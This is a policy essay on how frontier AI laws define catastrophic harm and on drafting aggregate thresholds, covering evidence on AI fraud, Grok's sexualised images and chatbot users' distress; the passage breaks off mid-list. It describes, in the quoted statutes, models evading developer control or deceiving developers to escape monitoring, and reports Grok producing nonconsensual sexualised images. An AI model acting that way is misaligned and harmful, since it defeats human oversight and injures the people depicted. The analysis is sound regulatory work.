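# Drafting options for cumulative and aggregate harm thresholds in frontier AI law

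## What do frontier AI laws count as catastrophic harm now?

Frontier AI laws place safety and disclosure duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. California, New York and Illinois each have one, and a bill in Congress would add a federal one. The state laws apply to "frontier developers", which are companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heavier duties. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a model, and report certain accidents to the state.

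All three laws use a single-incident test, which counts only the harm from one incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. If a model contributes to the same number of deaths one at a time, they don't count as a catastrophic risk that its developer must plan for. Counting small harms together would require a different trigger, the legal term for a condition that brings a duty or power into effect. Anyone drafting a new trigger has to start from the wording of the present one.

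### California's definition, piece by piece

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that only a few state bills address catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and that SB 53 was the first of them to become law.

The definition opens with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a risk can qualify before anyone has died, and a developer has to consider before release what its model might do. The Legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material". The text gives no figure for how likely a disaster must be to count as a material risk, whether one in a thousand or one in a million, and each large developer describes its own thresholds in its published plan.

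US frontier AI laws also require a causal link between the model and the harm. The developer's work on the model, or its release of the model, must "materially contribute" to the harm. The laws don't define this term either, but it presumably requires less than sole cause. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is the main cause of the deaths, but a model that supplied a missing step could still have contributed materially.

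The definition sets two separate thresholds, one for deaths and serious injuries combined and one for property damage. The first requires "more than 50", so the minimum is 51. Harm under one threshold does not count toward the other, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither. Property includes intangible property, but a separate section excludes loss of equity value, so a fall in share price does not count. "Serious injury" is not defined.

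All of this harm must arise "from a single incident", a phrase the Legislature also left undefined. A computer worm that spreads through four thousand companies over six weeks could count as one incident or four thousand. The phrase's scope is also ambiguous, because no comma separates "property" from "arising from a single incident", and American courts often apply a trailing phrase only to the item just before it. On that reading, the single-incident limit would apply to property damage but not to deaths. The argument probably fails, because the list of dangerous conduct is attached to the same phrase, so deaths would no longer have to result from that conduct either. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, paraphrases the same wording in Illinois law with the limit covering both deaths and property damage. Still, anyone redrafting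 the clause should add the missing comma.

The incident must involve the model doing something on a short list:

- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (theft by false pretense, which is getting someone's property by lying, counts as theft);
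- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers lawful activity of the federal government. The second covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This adds little, since the definition already requires material contribution. The third, for public information, has a larger effect. It excludes risk from anything a model outputs that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, so long as the other source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This could exclude much of what a chatbot tells people about medicines, diets or debt, because similar information is already on the web.

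The statute's reporting rule covers some smaller harms. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and a single bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control of the model or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable without any injury if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Harm from ordinary use is reportable only as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the 50-person threshold and the single-incident requirement still apply.

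### New York, Illinois and Congress

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same 50-person threshold, single-incident requirement and list of conduct as California's law. The bill that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people and did not contain the words "single incident". Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with wording nearly identical to California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators negotiated a few stronger measures back in. The rewrite, which repealed the earlier article, became law on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. Some law-firm notes still give the outdated figure of 100.

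Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's. Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly reported a difference, listing fraud among the Illinois crimes. The enacted text covers fraud only when it amounts to theft by false pretense, so it excludes deception that deprives people of something other than property.

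The federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin put forward on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a larger package, the Great American AI Act, whose June draft largely followed the states on catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act is not law. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

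All four texts share the 50 people, the $1 billion, the single incident, material contribution and the exclusions. They differ in these places:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted 2025 | Enacted; amended March 2026, effective January 2027 | Enacted July 2026, effective in stages from January 2027 | Bill |
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Same as California | Same as California | Help that is not publicly available; adds cyber weapons |
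| Theft of weights, or loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Same as California | Same as California | Reportable with no injury |
| Built-in review | Yearly, but only of which models and developers the law covers | Yearly report from 2028 may recommend any change | Yearly report from 2029 may recommend any change | Official may raise the computing and money thresholds |

As the last row shows, California's Department of Technology must reconsider the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". The agencies in New York and Illinois could at least recommend an aggregate test in their yearly reports.

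Under the federal bill, but not in any of the states, a model is assessed on whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. This comes close to measuring expected harm, which is the sum of every possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. But the assessment counts only harms that pass the single-incident test. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, pointed to a similar mismatch in the bill's reporting rules: three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, yet the government could act only on large events.

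### Sixty deaths in a day, sixty deaths in a year

Suppose a model running unattended attacks a hospital network and 60 patients die that day. This fits the definition because a single incident killed more than 50 people through a cyberattack that no human supervised. If the developer could have foreseen this as a material risk, it was a catastrophic risk under all four texts.

Now spread the deaths out. Sixty people in sixty towns die over the course of a year, each after acting on a wrong answer from the same model about a drug dose. This is aggregate harm, the sum of separate harms to different people or in different events. With h₁, h₂, …, h₆₀ as the number of deaths in each event, the two ways of counting look like this:

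- single-incident test: is the largest h greater than 50? The largest is 1, so no.
- aggregate test: is h₁ + h₂ + … + h₆₀ greater than 50? The sum is 60, so yes.

The second line depends on two unstated choices. The first is a grouping rule, which determines whether these sixty events belong together, for example because they involve the same model or the same kind of error. The second is a counting window, the period in which events are counted. The total is 60 with a window of any 12 months, but about five with a window of one month.

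Cumulative harm builds up over time through repeated events or exposure. It differs from aggregate harm, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Suppose each of the sixty people talked to the model every night for five months, the conversations fed a delusion, and each person then died by suicide. No single conversation caused a death, so a law that applied to each conversation separately would not cover even one of the deaths. The harm is cumulative within each person's life and aggregate across the sixty people. A provision that covers one kind of harm does not automatically cover the other.

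A model could also raise the death rate among its users without anyone being able to identify which deaths it caused. Suppose it has 100 million users, and 60 more of them die each year than would without it. That is an excess of 0.06 deaths per 100,000 users a year, which continues for as long as people keep using the product. This is a standing condition, meaning a continuing harm across a population with no single event that marks its start or end. Adding up incidents cannot capture this harm, because the individual incidents cannot be identified. A law would have to compare the observed rate with a baseline, the level of harm that would occur without the model.

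### What the European Union's definitions add up

A legislature can define the harm it regulates without setting a minimum number of deaths, as European law does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, described an emerging global baseline for frontier AI consisting of a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The definitions of harm behind these duties vary much more between jurisdictions than the duties do.

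The EU's AI Act of 2024 ties its main duties for the most capable general-purpose models to "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to those models' high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from damage to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security or to society in general, whether the damage has already happened or could reasonably be foreseen. The impact must be able to spread at scale. The European Commission also considers reach when deciding which models the rules cover, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model.

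Sixty deaths in a year or a standing condition could fit this definition if the effect on public health were significant. But the definition sets no number of victims, no period for counting them and no rule for grouping incidents, so developers can't tell from it when scattered harm becomes systemic. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 narrows the focus further, chiefly to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Of these, only harmful manipulation closely resembles everyday, diffuse harm.

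The Act's other definition, "serious incident" in Article 3(49), sets a much lower threshold. One death or serious harm to one person's health is enough. So is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly". Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents, so the sixty drug-dose deaths could produce up to sixty reports if someone connects each death to the model. The definition does not add the reports together, so an official would have to notice the pattern. A standing condition would produce no reports because there is no incident to describe.

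### Why deleting "single incident" would not be enough

The obvious repair to the American texts is to remove the offending words. It can be done neatly.

> *Illustrative amendment, in no bill:* strike "arising from a single incident involving" and insert "arising from".

The harm would then have to arise from a frontier model doing something on the list, whether in one incident or many.

The sixty drug-dose deaths do not count as catastrophic harm, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a listed crime or evade anyone's control. The exclusion for public information might also rule them out if the same wrong dose appears on a website.

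The sixty suicides would not count either, even though each is a death and the total passes 50. Encouraging a suicide is a separate crime in California, and neither it nor manslaughter is on the list. A prosecutor might try to fit an extreme case under murder, but would then have to show that the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight". The user read and answered every message, which might count as oversight. The text does not specify whose oversight matters, and the drafters do not appear to have had conversation in mind.

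If ten thousand swindlers used a model to write their messages and together stole $1.2 billion in a year, the loss would not count. Theft by false pretense is on the list, but the swindlers choose the victims and send the messages, so humans supervise the conduct throughout. If the swindlers instead left AI agents to find victims, talk to them and collect the money unattended, the conduct would qualify, and the words "single incident" would be the main obstacle to meeting the threshold. Deleting those words would bring in automated crime in bulk, whether theft, extortion or cyberattacks, where each event is small and no person watches over it. That category is not trivial and may well grow as agents do more unattended work, but it is a small part of diffuse harm.

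The definition also excludes many harms because of their type, regardless of the conduct that caused them. It covers only death, serious injury and harm to property. Depression might or might not count as a serious injury. The definition almost certainly excludes emotional dependence on a chatbot, the refusal of a job because of a biased screening tool, and an election in which many voters believed something false.

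Deleting the words would also leave the definition without a counting window, so the test would be whether a model will ever contribute to more than 50 deaths. For automated crime by a model with hundreds of millions of users, the answer might be yes on the day of release. That might be true for every developer, in which case the threshold would not separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. A serious amendment would have to replace the words and also revise the conduct list, the oversight condition, the kinds of harm and probably the public-information exclusion. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, took a small step in this direction with the phrase "series of cyberattacks".

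### The case for a narrow definition

Most of the reasons legislators and supporters gave for keeping the laws narrow concern who should carry the duties. The California Legislature found that the law should alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance, similarly praised the FRONTIER Act as a targeted approach to a handful of companies. These are decent reasons for a high computing threshold or a revenue test. They have little to do with which harms a covered company should count, since a law could cover the same few companies and require them to consider more harms.

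The Legislature said little about its choice of harms. Its findings name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which closely match the conduct list, but do not explain the words "single incident". The Illinois sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. If the purpose is to prevent sudden disasters, a definition designed for them is appropriate.

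A second argument concerns the order of regulation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that California chose to start with structured transparency and build the evidence for later regulation, without freezing a technology that many people regard as economically and scientifically important. This supports modest initial duties. It gives less support to a narrow definition, because developers that report only on catastrophic risk will produce evidence only about that risk.

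The desire for uniform rules gave later states a reason to copy California's 50-person, single-incident threshold, whether or not its wording was the best. Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Obernolte wanted "clear rules of the road" for developers across the country. Politics also mattered. Route Fifty attributed significant changes in the California bill to pressure from wealthy and powerful AI developers, and New York copied the changed bill.

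The statutes also suggest a practical reason for focusing on single events. California's reporting form must include the date of the incident and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Those details are easier to give for a cyberattack than for sixty deaths in sixty towns on different dates, or for a raised death rate, which has no date. When California's officials review which companies the law covers, they must prefer definitions that are simple, that a company can apply in advance and that outsiders can verify. The same preferences would favour a harm that everyone can see happen.

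The California findings leave out what is probably the strongest defence of focusing on sudden catastrophes. A sudden catastrophe leaves no time to correct course and may do more damage than the responsible company could ever pay for, so the law has to act beforehand. Regulators and courts have a chance to notice slow harm and respond while it is still going on, but only if someone is tracking it and another law provides a remedy.

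## How much diffuse harm has been measured, and can it be tied to one model?

An aggregate test requires a total for the harm and a reason to count that total against one developer's model. Police, journalists, campaign groups and AI companies have produced figures for fraud, sexualised images and signs of mental illness among chatbot users, though the figures differ a lot in quality. Critics can object that diffuse harm can be neither totalled nor attributed to one model, but this objection is much stronger against some of the figures than others.

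### Fraud that victims linked to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from people who have lost money or data to online crime. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) put total losses at $20.9 billion, from just over a million complaints. For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints related to AI. These 22,364 complaints involved losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Victims lost far less to criminals who used AI to pose as company executives in emails ($30 million) or as romantic partners ($19 million).

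These figures depend on what victims happened to write. The FBI applies the AI label when the information in a complaint refers to AI, and doesn't require evidence that the criminal used a model. A victim who spent months messaging a chatbot they believed was a person would have no reason to mention AI. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme might well mention it, even if a human wrote every message. The second error could be especially common in investment fraud, which accounts for most of the losses.

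The FBI compared the $632 million with the $8.6 billion that victims lost to all investment scams, and concluded that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most of the scammers had not used AI.

Many victims also never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that the true cost of online crime to Americans in 2025 was $148.2 billion and that of AI-enabled fraud was $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, which suggests that the group scaled up AI fraud by the same factor as other online crime. The $6.3 billion figure is a rough guess because victims of AI fraud may be more or less likely than other victims to report it.

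An aggregate threshold of $1 billion a year would fall between the two figures. The FBI's total is slightly below that threshold, and the true total would exceed it if victims failed to report just 11% of their losses. But the FBI's total covers every criminal and every AI tool, and the FBI did not break it down by model, so no developer could work out how much of it to attribute to its own model.

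### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking the account to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

The most quoted figure is 6,700 undressed images an hour from Grok's account. It is an average from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh's analysis of the account's posts over 24 hours, as Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) misattributes it to the research group AI Forensics and wrongly calls it a peak. The next five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to the full Bloomberg story in The Star, *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

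The AI Forensics study *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives no hourly figure. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January and had a Google model label each one. The model found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of the images and someone who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar proportions for clothing. The collection was not exhaustive, so the study gives percentages but not the total number of such images.

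Two other groups estimated totals. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used an analytics company's data to count 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account over nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and reviewed a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

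The campaign group behind the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) drew a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and scaled that up to about 3 million out of 4.6 million, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* set out. Dividing each total by the number of hours makes the estimates comparable:

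| Who counted | Period | What counted | Images an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women and children | About 11,400 |

All but one of the estimates are within a factor of two of each other, which is good agreement for a harm of this kind. Their different definitions could explain much of the gap. The exception is a far lower estimate from the detection company Copyleaks, which found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Copyleaks called this figure conservative, and it covers only images the company observed on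 the day the number of images began to rise sharply.

Estimates are less precise for rarer images. The Center's sample contained 101 images that appeared to show children, which it scaled up to about 23,000. Even if every label was right, chance alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still used the figure in December 2026, but as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That wording treats the middle of a range as a minimum, and it overstates what the Center counted, because the Center's definition of a sexualised image included people in swimwear.

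None of the researchers could measure consent directly. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were to someone else's post. That figure covers requests of every kind, but it suggests that few users were asking for pictures of themselves. The researchers also didn't estimate how many people the images showed. Three million images could mean a million victims or far fewer, and applying a law that counts people would require that estimate.

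Attribution, however, is unusually easy. Grok's own account posted the images, so it is clear which company's product made them. As a rough baseline, Conger and colleagues found that the account had posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature, so the volume rose about fourteenfold.

All of these counts cover public posts only, so the January totals are reasonable estimates for Grok's public account but a minimum for Grok as a whole. X restricted the account in January, but Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse online, had found that people used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women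 Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the problem had continued. Barmann's (2026) *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* reported that Virginia and Oregon sued over the images in November.

Incident databases would be a poor substitute for these counts. The incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has two entries titled *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). Both describe the same 3 million images, so a regulator adding up entries would count them as two incidents.

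### Signs of distress among chatbot users

The best-known figures on mental health come from OpenAI and concern its own product. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) gave the prevalence of three warning signs. Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or outputs in which a defined harm or warning sign appears. The last column below uses conversions from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which assumed 800 million weekly users.

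| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The two suicide percentages also differ slightly in scope, because the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages includes implicit ones too. Later writers have mixed up the categories. For example, Gomez and colleagues gave 0.07% as the share of users at risk of "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation", though OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning alone is twice as high.

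A weekly figure also doesn't give a yearly total. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the total for the year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people every week. OpenAI did not publish the data needed to calculate the actual number. A law with a 12-month counting window would have to require a count of separate people over those 12 months.

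Above all, these are signs of distress, not evidence that ChatGPT caused harm. Some of these users may have been safer for having talked to it, for example if it gave them a crisis line number. Applying a law about harm would require knowing how many people in crisis received a bad answer and what happened to them afterwards.

OpenAI has published figures related to the first of these numbers, but not the number itself. It estimated that an update had cut the rate of undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but didn't give the rate before or after. It also reported that the new model complied with its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide. But OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they were difficult, so multiplying the other 9% by 1.2 million people would give a meaningless result. It is also uncertain what counts as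 a bad answer, since the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge the model's responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

In *Who's in charge?* (2026), Sharma and other Anthropic researchers studied a different risk in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which is roughly a conversation's potential to distort what users believe, value or do. They found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025, as Gomez and colleagues summarised. A conversation that could distort a belief may not have done so. The rise could come from changes in who uses Claude and what they discuss, as well as from changes in the model.

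### When most alarms are false

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so a company has to use an automated detector. The detector's mistakes matter much more when what it is looking for is rare.

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people, are in a mental-health crisis. The detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who really are in crisis. It also has 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. The flags then add up like this:

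- real cases: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- false alarms: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- total: 900 + 9,990 = 10,890

Only 8% of the people flagged are in crisis. A company that reported the total number flagged would overstate the number in crisis about elevenfold. OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

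The raw total would also understate change. If the company improved its product and the number of people in crisis fell 30%, from 1,000 to 700, the detector would flag only about 2% fewer people, 10,623 instead of 10,890.

There is a standard correction for this, for anyone who knows the detector's error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which gives the correct 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 1% but the company estimates it at 1.05%, the formula gives 0.04%, and if the company estimates it at 0.95%, the formula gives 0.16%. An error of 0.05 percentage points can therefore lower or raise the answer by more than half. OpenAI did not publish error rates for its detectors, so outsiders can't make the correction or judge how far off the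 figures might be.

The same detector would do well on Grok's images because sexualised images were common there. If half of 1 million images are sexualised, it flags 450,000 correctly and 5,000 wrongly, so 99% of its flags are right. For images of children, which made up about 0.5% of the total, only 31% of its flags would be right, so it mattered that Bouchaud reviewed the images of apparent minors by hand. Classifier error is mainly a serious problem for rare outputs, so it isn't a general argument against counting diffuse harm.

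### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect count of people in crisis would not show how many the chatbot had harmed. People had delusions and planned suicide before chatbots existed, and OpenAI wrote that distress is present in every society. To measure the harm a model adds, a researcher has to subtract a baseline, and there is no obvious one for mental health. Heavy chatbot users differ from other people, and some use chatbots heavily because they are already lonely or unwell.

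Fraud has the same gap. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 33% in 2024, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion, and by another 26% in 2025. AI may have sped up the growth in 2025 while something else slowed it down, or it may have made little difference. We can't tell which from the totals. The FBI only began counting AI-related complaints in 2025, so there is no earlier count to compare.

The problem is worst for harm that builds up slowly in one person. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argued in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that people overlook such harm partly because it leaves little to examine. An investigator can copy a dangerous answer and test it again, but a user's gradual loss of confidence in their own judgement leaves no such record, and every reply that contributed to it may look supportive when read alone. In their example, a user keeps asking an assistant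 whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted, and the assistant keeps agreeing over many sessions.

Cause is just as hard to establish. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. Li and colleagues wrote that separating these possibilities requires suitable comparisons and repeated observations. They also warned that an average can hide a small group that is doing badly, and that searching through subgroups to find one can produce false findings. Their paper presents an argument and contains no measurements of harm. They did not assume that repeated use is harmful, and noted that studies of AI companions have found short-term reductions in loneliness.

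Li and colleagues are also right that difficulty in detecting a harm is no evidence that the harm is absent, and legislators should take that seriously. But the difficulty isn't evidence that the harm is present either, and a law that imposes duties once harm passes a numerical threshold needs more evidence than a plausible mechanism.

The baseline objection is strong against some measures and almost irrelevant to others. A threshold for excess deaths needs a baseline by definition, but a threshold for sexualised images of real people does not, because each image is a separate act that wrongs its subject whether or not other websites are making similar ones.

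### Several models in one crime

Even a well-documented loss may involve products from several companies. The FBI described investment swindlers who use AI to hold thousands of different-looking conversations, and others who use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities. One gang could do all of this and steal $300,000 using a text model from one developer, a voice cloner from a second and a video generator from a third.

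The law could count the full $300,000 against each developer, but the three totals would then add up to $900,000, three times what the victims lost. It could divide the loss equally, at $100,000 each, but the division would be arbitrary, and each developer's share would shrink if the criminals used more tools. Or it could count only losses that would not have happened without the particular model. This might give zero for all three developers if the gang could easily have replaced any of the models with a competitor's product, even though AI made the crime possible.

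Counting the full loss against each model involved fits best with the present laws. They require only that a model contributed materially, and more than one model can do that for the same loss. Double counting matters little if each developer faces its own threshold and nobody adds the developers' totals together. But someone still has to find out which models the gang used. The victim rarely knows, and if the gang ran a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer has no record of the conversations.

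### What developers can and cannot see

When criminals use a hosted chatbot, the developer has a record of the conversation but usually not of what followed. It may see a user ask for a persuasive message to an elderly widow, but it won't see the bank transfer, which only her bank can see. Gomez and colleagues, who tested reporting criteria on ten real incidents, called this problem "detection asymmetry", because the company that holds the data can't tell whether the harm has reached a threshold, and those who could assess the harm can't see what led to it. They added that developers have the least incentive of anyone to report.

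Mental-health harm is also hard to measure. A conversation about suicide may stop, and the developer can't tell from its logs whether the user died, recovered or switched to another chatbot. Even during a conversation, warning signs can be hard to spot, and OpenAI has described recognising risk that only becomes clear over time as a difficult, long-term challenge. Lawsuits reveal some outcomes, and a California court has combined several mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*. But lawsuits include only people who connected the harm to the chatbot and found a lawyer, so they can't show the total harm.

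The developer also decides what to publish. OpenAI chose the three warning signs, built the detectors and decided when to report. It deserves some credit for publishing the results, but nobody outside the company can check them. It warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that future measurements might not be comparable with these. If its figure for psychosis doubled next year, readers could not tell whether more users were showing signs of it or the detector had improved.

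The Grok figures exist largely because the posts were public, and even then outside researchers have met resistance. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images on the platform. Musk also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when the Center published its Grok estimate, according to Conger and colleagues. If a law relied on volunteers to count harms, they could be shut out or sued.

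### How a law could get better numbers

Much of this can be fixed, and most of the remedies are already in use somewhere. The most useful is probably a sampling audit, in which trained people check a random sample. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did roughly this for Grok, with AI assistance. In the example of the 10,890 flagged users, auditors could review a random 1,000 and expect to find about 83 real cases, which would put the total among all flagged users at about 900, give or take 190.

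The 100 people the detector missed are harder to find. They are spread among 989,110 unflagged users, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. Finding one would be consistent with anything from a few missed cases to about 550. Auditors could find more by sampling more heavily from users who came close to being flagged, but they would still need to read many private conversations, which is a real drawback in a law meant to protect users.

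Surveys can capture fraud losses that victims never report. Researchers ask a random sample of the public whether they have lost money, then scale up the answers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used a global cybercrime estimate of $500 billion a year, which drew on surveys of British businesses and American individuals and on cybersecurity spending. It treated losses reported to the FBI as a lower bound. Surveys would do little to show whether AI was involved, though, because victims can't report what they didn't notice. Police who seize a gang's computers could record which models it had used. That sample would be far from random, but it would connect some losses to particular models.

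Companies also need to measure the same things. Gomez and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's warning signs and Anthropic's disempowerment potential overlap but don't match, so nobody can compare the two products or add up the results. They argued that agreed categories of harm have to come before any threshold. This seems right for mental health, where even clinicians disagree. Agreement is less urgent for fraud, where dollars lost are a fairly clear unit.

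A statute could help most with access to data, because only a legislature can compel it. It could require developers to let auditors draw samples and test the detectors, which would fix the lack of published error rates almost immediately. These audits would not show what happened to users after they logged off. That would require a link to medical or death records, with much stronger privacy safeguards. The audits also would not help with models that people run on their own machines.

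Finally, a law can accept a range instead of a single number. The cybercrime estimate that Anterola and colleagues used has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which is very wide but still enough to show that cybercrime as a whole exceeds $1 billion a year. The range for AI-related fraud, $893 million to $6.3 billion, includes that threshold, so the law would have to state which end counts. For example, it could require a closer investigation when the top of the range passes the threshold, and impose heavier duties only when the bottom does.

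> *This illustrative clause is not from any bill.* At least once a year, a large frontier developer shall estimate the prevalence of each listed harm from a random sample that an independent auditor has drawn and checked. The developer shall publish the estimate as a range, with the sample size and the error rates of any automated detector.

### Which of the three harms is countable today

The images that Grok posted publicly are the only one of the three cases that researchers can already count fairly well and tie to one product. Separate teams got similar totals, sampling error is small except for the rarest images, and Grok's own account posted them. Researchers can't yet do the same for the private images, but an audit could count them if xAI had to open its records.

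For fraud, there is a usable minimum estimate of national harm but almost no data on the harm tied to any particular model. This evidence could justify a duty to investigate or an industry-wide rule, but not yet a threshold based on the harm from each developer's models. For mental health, OpenAI can count warning signs among its own users, with an unknown margin of error. Nobody has a credible count of the harm that chatbots cause, and getting one would take years of research comparing users with similar non-users.

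The present definition of catastrophic risk covers theft, although nobody can yet attribute theft to a model at scale. It leaves out sexualised images, even though researchers counted millions of them within weeks.

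## How could a law group separate events and total them over a year?

Suppose investigators had complete records of every fraud that one model assisted in a year, which nobody has today. They count 200,000 frauds with an average loss of $6,000, or $1.2 billion in total. Whether this exceeds a $1 billion threshold depends on five choices that a drafter has to make:

1. the unit of harm, such as deaths, injured people or dollars
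2. the grouping rule
3. the counting window
4. whether successive versions of a model count as one model
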